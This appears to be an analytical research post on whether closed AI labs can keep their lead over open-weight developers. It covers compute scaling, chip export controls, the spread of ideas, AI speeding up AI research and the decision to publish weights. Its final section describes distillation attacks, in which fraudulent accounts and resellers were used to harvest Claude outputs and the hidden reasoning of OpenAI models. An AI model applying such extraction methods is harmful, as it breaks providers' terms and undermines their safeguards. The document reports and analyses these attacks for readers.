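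The follower's lag in time also grows. The leader had the follower's present compute at the time *s* when 12^*s* = 3^*t*, which gives *s* = 0.44*t* and a lag of 0.56*t*. The lag is the same for any measure that rises with compute, whether or not the measure has a ceiling. In year 20 the follower's loss is almost as low as the leader's, but the leader reached the follower's level more than eleven years earlier.

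A follower on a fixed budget that had caught up with the leader at the start of 2023 would have been about 20 months behind three years later. Most estimates put open-weight developers only three to ten months behind, and the estimates differ on whether the lag has grown at all. If the lag stays at *L* years, the follower's effective compute is *b*^(*t* − *L*), which grows at the same rate as the leader's *b*^*t*. Open-weight developers must therefore be raising their spending about as fast as the closed labs, or borrowing from the closed labs' work, or both.

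Improvements that everyone can use would not be enough to close the gap. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) points out that a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if an improvement helps both sides equally. At the leader's pace in the example, a tenfold gap in effective compute is a lag of 11 months, while a lag of four months means a gap of only 2.3-fold.

A follower that borrows from the leader can stay a steady distance behind, as a model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows. Each month the follower advances by its own research, *r*, plus a fixed share, *δ*, of the gap to the leader. If the leader advances at a constant speed *v*, the gap settles at (*v* − *r*) / *δ*, because a wider gap leaves more to copy and the follower speeds up until it matches the leader's speed. In an illustrative case with a six-month lag, the follower closes about 11% of the gap each month,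 and 81% of its progress initially comes from borrowing. Nobody has measured that 81%, which is derived by assuming both the six-month lag and that the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Such a follower cannot overtake by borrowing, since there is less to borrow as it gets closer.

So the second premise might be true in a modest form. If the lag stays at a few months, the leader keeps a roughly constant multiple of the follower's effective compute. The gap in log(1/error) then stays the same size, even though the gap in loss closes.

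### Which abilities have a ceiling

Many measures with a ceiling have a closely related measure without one, as accuracy does in log(1/error). Suppose an answer is a sequence of *T* tokens, each with an independent chance of being wrong. If *L* is the part of the loss that training can still remove, the model gets one token right with probability e^(−*L*) and the whole answer right with probability e^(−*LT*). When errors are rare, the error rate is about *LT*. Since *L* falls as a power of compute, *C*, log(1/error) rises in proportion to log *C*, without limit. Halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute, which the leader in the example gains in 1.8 years and the follower in 4.1.

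Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a test score, but it cuts daily failures from ten to one for a company that runs a thousand jobs a day. Epoch's capability index is closer to log(1/error) than to a test score, because it rises roughly in line with log *C*. The average gap on that index was nearly the same in Epoch's two reports, as expected if the ratio of effective compute had hardly changed.

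Task length depends on accuracy in a similar way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task in which every step has to be right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the longest task it completes with probability *s* has *H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps. For an even chance of success, *H* is 69 steps at *p* = 0.99 and 693 at *p* = 0.999, so raising accuracy per step by 0.9 percentage points makes the longest feasible task about ten times as long.

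The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asking them to keep a running total as new words came in. Models that answered without first reasoning step by step became less accurate as their own earlier mistakes piled up, so the formula overestimated their performance. Reasoning models did not have this problem. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one response, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and the older open-weight DeepSeek-R1 just over 100. The differences between these models would have looked much smaller on short questions.

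In many games, a player's strength can grow without limit, even though its win rate cannot exceed 100%. In the usual model of such contests, each player has a strength *γ*, and player 1 beats player 2 with probability *γ*₁ / (*γ*₁ + *γ*₂). Chess programs can keep getting stronger for a very long time, but a program running on a cheap phone already beats the world champion, so more strength gives no further advantage against human opponents.

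A lead in computing power still gives a lasting lead in ability against another program. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. A model with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the games. If that pattern held elsewhere, a follower with a steady four-month lag would lose about 70% of its contests with the leader, and a follower on a fixed budget would lose more than 99% after four years. Ability at Hex is capped at perfect play, but adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed to reach that cap by seven. Perfect play is presumably a long way off in a contest as complicated as defending a computer network.

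There are two related measures, and which one matters depends on what people want from the model. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks the model's work every few hours and wants it to be right. This engineer will eventually hardly notice whether the model was very expensive to train. The other wants to hand over the longest task the model can manage, and will always prefer the leader's model.

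Some dangerous abilities have a ceiling, beyond which a better model may add little to the harm. Examples are reliably guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon and reproducing a known software flaw. A lead in computing power can delay the spread of these abilities but cannot prevent it, so safety may come to depend on the average alignment of many models or on the worst of them. The hope that a lead brings dominance rests on abilities with no obvious ceiling, such as reaching more targets, adapting an attack faster to the defence, or designing the next generation of AI, where a slightly better model may always be worth having.

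Misalignment can also be measured in two ways, by the share of tests on which a model misbehaves and by the expected damage from its failures. The share cannot go below zero, and it may fall every year. Expected damage would still rise if the damage from each failure grew faster than the share fell, which could happen because more capable models can do more harm.

### How much depends on the assumptions

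The follower on a fixed budget catches up only because it benefits from everyone's progress in algorithms, and small developers may benefit less than the model assumes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from small models and measured the extra compute needed to reach the same loss. The improvements they tested this way gave less than a tenfold gain in efficiency in all, whereas earlier research had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. The researchers attribute most of the rest to two changes that help more at larger scale, chiefly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

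The theorems hold for any *a* > 1, so they would still apply if small developers progressed more slowly, but convergence would come decades later. If *a* is 1.5 instead of 3 in the worked example, the loss gap peaks at 0.59 after almost six years. In year 20 it is still 0.29, which is the peak gap in the original example.

Leaders could also stay ahead by keeping their best methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined this using the scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Some companies got much more out of their compute than others, but mainly with smaller models. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. Methods that spread through the whole field made compute about 7.5 times as productive over the period, or roughly threefold a year, which is close to what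 the meek-models argument assumes. These results are mildly encouraging for followers, but the data end before the present generation of models, and secrecy may matter more now.

The assumption that the leader's spending grows exponentially matters little, because Fogelson and colleagues prove that exactly the same measures are meek if compute grows as a power of time, *t*^*b* against *t*^*a*. The result would be different if growth stopped completely. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue that growth in the length of tasks AI can do is proportional to growth in compute, so halving compute growth would halve growth in task length. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, which slow after about 2028, they expected AI to manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. Their model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research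 without more compute.

A slowdown by the leader may not help the follower quickly. If the leader in the worked example stops raising its budget after year four, both developers' effective compute triples each year from then on, and the leader keeps 256 times as much as the follower. The lag keeps growing for another five years, because the follower is still working through levels that the leader passed quickly, and then stays at about five years.

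The theory does not cover contests in which only rank counts. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the leader wins it even when its lead has shrunk to almost nothing. The same is true of a race to find a software flaw first. But when the gaps are small, first place can change hands often, and different developers may hold it in different fields. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found signs of this on LM Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The top of the ranking became more crowded, and developers improved most in the categories where they were behind, yet they kept distinct strengths.

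The theorems' biggest limitation is that they describe the very long run. On a measure with a ceiling, such as success rate, the gap grows before it shrinks, and it peaks later for harder tasks. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with a leader and a follower that were level when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. With their constants, the gap in success rates peaks at about 10 percentage points around the start of 2025 on four-minute tasks, about 34 points in late 2026 on one-hour tasks, and about 47 points in 2028 on four-hour tasks. They call these estimates stylised, and the same extrapolation has the leader finishing tasks by 2040 that would take a person thousands of years. The order of the peaks is more believable than the dates. As people take on longer tasks, they keep reaching ones where the gap has yet to peak.

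Gundlach and colleagues, in the original meek-models paper, also doubted that their argument would apply to newer ways of training. The argument assumes that all models learn to predict the same fixed body of human text. A model that learns by trial and error, or from data written by other models, may pick up skills that are not in that text, and there may be no common floor for the follower to approach. Even for ordinary training, the timing is sensitive to the formula used. An older estimate of how loss falls with compute would put the peak about ten years after the start. If AI becomes powerful enough to shape events before the gap closes, its later closing will not affect the lead argument.

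## Compute, copied ideas and automated research

Under the fixed-budget follower theory, open-weight developers should fall further behind every year. They have stayed three to ten months behind, so something has been making up for their smaller budgets. The lag will grow if that help stops and could disappear if it increases. The second premise therefore depends on who can buy chips, how fast ideas spread, whether AI speeds up its own development, and who still publishes weights.

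### A tenfold gap in spending

In April 2026 Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, compared the compute budgets of rich and poor labs. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. OpenAI's advantage was even larger.

Ho considers three ways a poorer lab could get more out of its compute: inventing better methods than richer labs do, copying their methods, or training on their models' outputs. The test for each is whether it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one.

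In the earlier worked example, a four-month lag is a 2.3-fold gap. At that pace, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute must be about four times as efficient as the leader to be only four months behind.

Ho doubts that invention could do this. A shortage of compute does push labs towards designs that use less of it, and a failed gamble wastes less compute when training runs are small. DeepSeek, for example, devised a way to shrink the working memory its models need and a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. But labs use most of their compute for experiments, and rich labs can run more of them. Rich labs can also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for the cost of living. The transformer came from Google, and reasoning models came from OpenAI. Ho thinks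 that training on rivals' outputs helps poorer labs most, perhaps reducing the compute they need several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

Epoch AI's records of individual models show how much efficiency can contribute to a model's capabilities. They list each model's training compute in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations) and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The compute figure for GPT-5 is a guess.

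| Model | Released | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139 |
| Grok 3 (closed) | February 2025 | 350 | 139 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open-weight) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, with roughly a ninetieth of the compute. xAI was probably inefficient for its size, so the comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency. The compute used to train the main open-weight models hardly changed in 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot all used between 3.4 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, yet the best scores rose by about six points between January and November. These developers kept pace that year by getting more out of each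 training run, whether through their own ideas or other people's. The figures exclude compute used for experiments, which may have grown.

This surprised people who follow open models closely. In February, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that many experts would have expected the gap to grow, given how much more the American labs can spend. By July, when Kimi K3 came out, Lambert thought the gap might even be narrowing. In a podcast that month, *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand suggested several reasons. Chinese labs have far fewer customers, so they can put a larger share of their chips into research. Their teams are young, have two or three hundred people, and focus almost entirely on making one model very good. Catching up may also take fewer resources than leading, because a follower can skip some of the leader's dead ends. A Moonshot engineer told Lambert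 that it helps not to be pushing the frontier.

So a tenfold gap in total spending probably overstates the gap in research. The gap may also be growing. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of that money is spent on serving customers. But if the leaders' training compute doubled relative to the followers', and nothing offset it, the lag would grow by about 3.3 months at the pace in the worked example.

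### Chips and export controls

Chinese developers could not close the gap by raising money alone, because the United States restricts which chips they can buy and has tightened these controls in stages since October 2022. Chinese companies have got round the controls by smuggling chips and, often more simply, by renting them in data centres outside China. Lambert and Brand believe that smuggling and renting both increased a great deal in the six to nine months before Kimi K3, and that Chinese labs therefore had much more compute for their 2026 models than for the previous generation.

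On 19 November 2026 the US government moved to restrict this renting. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the Commerce Department, said its new rule was meant to stop companies from evading the controls through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until the middle of February 2027, to get a licence.

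"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024. At typical efficiency, training a model with DeepSeek-R1's compute on that many chips would take about five months, and a frontier model would take far longer. So the threshold is low enough to matter if the government enforces it. The rule adds together linked data centres that work as one, so a company cannot avoid the threshold simply by spreading a large training run over several connected sites.

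Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). US officials already suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips. In late November the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte was trying to trace Nvidia GB300 servers that had reportedly turned up in Shanghai after it shipped them legally to a customer in Malaysia, according to a news summary that ran beside 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026).

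The rule cannot have affected any model released so far. If it works, the effect should appear in models that Chinese labs train from the spring of 2027, so a steady lag up to December 2026 is weak evidence of whether it will work. The rule does not affect chips already in China, and how strict its licence requirement is depends on the officials who grant the licences.

China's other way around the controls is to make its own chips. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Meituan released a version of its LongCat model and said it had trained it entirely on Chinese chips. Lambert and Brand think this is very likely true. They expect developers to use Chinese chips first for running models, which would free Nvidia chips for training. Ho thought in April that the compute gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because China cannot expand its chip production quickly, and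 that the longer term was much harder to predict. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, had said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might actually be widening.

### How ideas spread

A poorer lab can learn a method from others instead of discovering it. It can hire people who know the method, read what others publish, or work backwards from what a rival's product does. Even without details, labs that learn something is possible know where to put their effort.

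Reasoning models are the best-known case. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI published little about the training, but it revealed that it had used reinforcement learning and that results improved when the model reasoned for longer. DeepSeek published R1, with a description of its method, 130 days later. In training, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem with a checkable answer, and the method reinforces the steps that led to above-average scores within the group. Ho cites estimates of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and, much less certainly, 4 × 10^25 for o1. If those are right, DeepSeek matched o1-preview on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute.

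The same thing has happened outside language models. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

Copying still takes time and money. Even a lab that knew exactly what to do would need perhaps three months for a new training run, by Ho's estimate, while the leader kept improving its models. Labs rarely have such exact knowledge. Z.ai and MiniMax spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would hardly need to do if they could copy complete training recipes from frontier labs.

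Ideas also flow towards the leaders. Closed labs can read everything that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish but publish little themselves, so publication probably favours them. Researchers also move in both directions. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, but many more move from universities, which have little compute, to companies that have a lot. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Ho concludes that copying helps poorer labs somewhat more than rich ones, but not nearly enough to offset a tenfold gap.

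Lambert is more hopeful for the followers. Chinese labs deliberately build on one another's published work, while people in Silicon Valley share technical secrets with friends after work. Followers that pool their discoveries waste less effort than leaders that each repeat the same experiments in secret. This could partly explain why four Chinese companies with similar, modest training budgets all improved so quickly in 2025.

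The leading labs behave as if leaks matter. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR study its research from the inside, then cut much of the evidence from the public version. Anthropic told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic would have had little reason to make these cuts if its rivals could not use the information.

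### AI that does AI research

A leading lab could also use its models to extend its lead. If it trains a model that is good at programming and running experiments, its staff can use that model for months before anyone outside has it. This speeds up their research, so the next model arrives sooner and is even better at research. A developer that is behind gains less because it has a weaker model and fewer chips to run copies of it. Ho expects this effect to matter within a few years and to widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

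The loop could also stall. Good ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, or researchers may have to wait for experiments that only more chips can speed up. Kwa, who works at METR, examined a simple version of this problem in which every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If people used to spend half their time on the other work, even instant coding could at most double the output.

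METR's study of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence so far. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the numbers behind this estimate. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

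METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) noted that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make very important contributions to model training without human help.

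The figure may be too high. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, making its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more to benchmarks. Outsiders also can't check the redacted evidence, which METR found more informative than what it could publish.

Anthropic's statements suggest a similar speedup. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. However, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a single jump when Mythos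 appeared, with no change in pace before or after, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

The evidence from Google DeepMind is more limited. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design, train and debug its successors (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks.

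A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than METR's study. 商傳媒 mentioned that Kavukcuoglu had also taken over the development of Gemini after a reorganisation in August, which could have quickened the releases too. Frequent releases do not show that each model is a larger advance, and Google had been behind. Gemini 4 Argon, the first of the four, tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index. It was still behind the two leading models, but this was the closest Gemini had been to the frontier since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If Anthropic has sped up more than Google has, the first company unable to keep up with the frontier could be another closed lab.

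### How large a speed-up would break the steady lag

Whether a follower can keep up when the leader's research speeds up depends less on the size of the speed-up than on how much of it the follower shares. Suppose a follower starts six months behind and the leader's research then becomes *k* times as fast. If the follower keeps its old pace, its lag *t* months after the speed-up is *t* − (*t* − 6)/*k*, once the first six months have passed. The lag then grows by 1 − 1/*k* months every month, so even a small speed-up eventually pushes it past any fixed limit.

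A follower that borrows does much better. In Gan's model, described earlier, the follower's monthly progress is its own research, *r*, plus a fixed share, *δ*, of the gap in ability. When the leader's speed rises from *v* to *kv*, that gap settles at (*kv* − *r*)/*δ*. Dividing the gap by the leader's new speed gives a lag of (1 − *r*/*kv*)/*δ*, which cannot exceed 1/*δ* however fast the leader goes. The last two columns below assume that the follower's own research provided a fifth of its progress before the leader sped up, so *δ* is 0.133 a month and the limit is 7.5 months.

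| Leader's speed-up (*k*) | Lag after two years, follower gets no benefit (months) | Settled lag, follower keeps borrowing (months) | Settled gap in ability, as a multiple of the original gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 11.1 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

A speed-up of 1.15 would be hard to detect for years because estimates of the lag already differ so much. A speed-up of 2 that the follower could not share would push the lag past ten months in a little over a year. If the follower can borrow from the leader, the lag barely changes, but the gap in ability more than doubles because each month of lag now represents twice as much progress. The gap in ability matters more than the lag if the leader's advantage lies in what its models can do.

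An earlier speed-up in AI progress spread to open-weight developers. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as earlier kinds of model on three of its four measures. Open-weight developers copied the approach within months, and their lag behind closed labs stayed within its usual range.

Open-weight developers seem to have shared at least part of the current speed-up. If Anthropic had doubled its pace in October 2025 and open-weight developers had kept the same pace as before, a lag of three and a half months would have grown to almost nine by December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of about three months on the Progress Index, with no upward trend. The gap could still be growing on the harder private tests, which showed longer lags in early 2026, or if Anthropic's unreleased models are counted. Even so, open-weight developers have probably sped up too.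 They can also use AI, including closed labs' commercial models where they can get access, to write code and run experiments.

A closed lab that wanted to pull further ahead would have to stop others from borrowing its ideas as well as speed up its own work. It could delay its releases, sell its best models only to selected customers, or reveal less about its methods. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly even in public models and are getting harder to measure. The steady lag between closed and open-weight models could therefore start to grow well before outsiders noticed.

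### The decision to publish

Even if developers can build frontier models, an open-weight frontier depends on them choosing to publish the weights, which they don't have to do. If the best open-weight developers kept their next models private, the lag between open-weight and closed models would grow by a day every day, even if those developers were catching up with the closed labs.

Companies publish weights mainly because they earn money from something else. Amazon sells computing, and a free model that runs best on its hardware gives customers a reason to rent that hardware. Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*, reports that Amazon's earlier Nova models were closed and that it set up the team behind Ergo only eleven months before the launch. Customers had asked in particular for an open-weight model from an American provider, according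 to Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that anyone can download Ergo, but Amazon also rents it out on its cloud service Bedrock and plans to offer a version about five times as fast on its own new chips.

Alibaba has a similar motive, since its small Qwen models bring developers to its cloud. It has been less consistent about releasing the weights of its large models. Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, was available only through Alibaba's service, and by the following spring the company seemed to be moving further towards closed releases. In July 2026 it announced that its next large model would have open weights.

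Meta has also wavered over whether to release open models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" that open models protect privacy and become safer because many people examine them. According to later reports, Meta considered a closed model in place of its largest Llama 4, and then planned to keep its next generation closed. Meta then said that it would eventually offer open versions. By December 2026 one of them, Muse Spark Open, was among the open-weight models that Amazon compared with Ergo. On a coding test that Amazon ran, Muse Spark Open solved 57% of the tasks and Ergo solved 74%.

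OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 was a smaller change of course than it seemed. Two days later the company launched GPT-5, which used perhaps 13 times as much training compute and scored ten points higher on Epoch's index. A closed lab can publish a weaker model like gpt-oss-120b without giving up its lead, and may take some customers from other open-weight developers by doing so.

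Companies that sell little except their models have the most difficult decision about whether to publish them. Publishing gets a lesser-known developer noticed. After DeepSeek-R1 made its maker famous, several Chinese companies also published models, including Baidu, which had been committed to closed ones. But anyone can host an open-weight model and compete with its developer on price. The shares of Z.ai and MiniMax, both publicly listed, fell sharply in the days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, presumably because investors knew that the two companies' customers could easily switch to a better model. MiniMax had already been making its licences more restrictive. A developer in this position needs either steady revenue or patient investors to keep paying for larger training runs whose results it gives away.

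The Chinese government may supply some of the missing incentive. In a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping committed China to openness and open source as a strategy, but gave little detail. Brand wondered whether MiniMax would return to freer licences as a result. State support makes a sudden end to Chinese open-weight releases less likely as long as openness serves China's interests, for instance by making other countries less dependent on American companies. But the government could quickly reverse the policy if it came to see its best models as military assets.

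So few companies publish the weights of models near the frontier that one company's decision can change the lag by months. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days because Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro a month before. If Moonshot had kept the weights private, the lag might have been as long as 177 days, the figure for Ergo. American labs would then have had a longer lead over the models the public could download, but Moonshot and anyone it shared the model with would still have had it.

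## Distillation: training on a rival's outputs

Open-weight developers can also borrow from a closed lab without knowing its methods, by questioning the lab's model and training their own models on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a US official told Reuters Washington considers this the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called it one factor among several. If Washington is right, closed labs could lengthen their lead considerably by stopping the practice.

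### How distillation works

The developer first collects prompts in areas where its own model is weak. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and keeps the useful replies, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. It then fine-tunes its own model, the student, to predict those replies one token at a time. After that, the student goes through reinforcement learning, where it has to write its own attempts at each problem, so a rival's outputs cannot replace them. Writing these attempts takes most of the computing power in this stage.

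In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert estimates that a typical fine-tuning set has around a million prompts and thinks finding good ones is often the hardest part. Training for a narrow purpose may take far fewer. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the developer pays for a hard answer once and can reuse it as often as it likes.

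The term "distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. In the 2015 method, the student model learns to match the probability that the teacher model gives to every possible next token. Commercial services do not reveal enough of these probabilities, so people who distill closed models have to train on the text instead. Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate all the probabilities.

### Permitted and prohibited uses

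Labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones without objection. The dispute is about training on the outputs of another company's model against its terms. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids it unless it has given permission. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese developer that uses Claude breaks the rules even if it never trains on the output.

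Distillation is not in itself illegal, even when it breaks a provider's terms. Academics and small American developers worried about these terms in 2022 and 2023, but the worry faded because no provider took action against them, as Lambert recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. In July 2026 the White House also distinguished between kinds of distillation. Its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, praised "legitimate" distillation as vital to open innovation in the same week that the administration accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

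### How much the student gains

In January 2025, DeepSeek tested distillation on its own model by fine-tuning several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI compared the results, in per cent, on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and the science test GPQA. Active parameters are those a model uses for any given token.

| Model | Active parameters (billion) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
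|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32B | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14B | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7B | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student solved most of the MATH problems, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A small model seems to have much more room for skill at a familiar kind of problem than for broad scientific knowledge.

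Ho, who wrote Epoch's analysis, estimated how much more compute the student models would have needed to do as well without training on R1's outputs. The estimate was several times as much on GPQA and a hundred times or more on MATH. Results this far apart suggest that single tests are a poor guide, so Ho also looked at broader evidence. Olmo 3, a fully open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training data. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Ho's weak guess, based on this patchy evidence, is that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold.

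At the leader's pace in the earlier worked example, a threefold saving equals about five months of progress. Many estimates of the whole lag are also about five months, so if Ho's guess is right, open-weight developers might be about twice as far behind without distillation.

Lambert doubts that the benefit is that large or easy to measure in months. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is only the start of a long training process, and reinforcement learning now contributes more of the final performance than it used to. Outputs from some teachers make a student worse, often unpredictably. Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a new field where American labs are far ahead, such as research-level physics. Ho's best evidence comes from models that were trained on R1's outputs and received little reinforcement learning of their own, so it may overstate what a developer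 with a full training process gains in 2026.

A student model can learn much more from a teacher's reasoning than from its answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. After training on questions and bare answers, it solved 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems. Training on reasoning from small commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models raised this to between 52% and 55%. On harder problems, the score rose only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Part of the large gain probably came from learning to write out steps, which the student could have learned from many teachers. OpenAI ran a similar test with a teacher at the level of its Astra models, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). On cybersecurity tests, students trained on the teacher's full reasoning generally did better than those trained on the summaries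 and final answers shown to users.

### Allegations and replies

The most detailed public accusation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers reached Claude mostly through resellers that spread the traffic over large networks of accounts. Anthropic identified the developers from technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

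Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, a significant amount given that the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. Lambert considered DeepSeek's share negligible, which may be a little too dismissive. Ho notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and DeepSeek's exchanges would come close to that total if they were as long as Lambert's upper estimate for the other two labs' exchanges. However, many of DeepSeek's requests were for Claude to grade answers or rewrite politically sensitive ones, which needs shorter replies.

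That month, Google also reported a distillation campaign of over 100,000 requests against Gemini, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to Congress, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt since early July to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but gave no hard evidence, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) pointed out.

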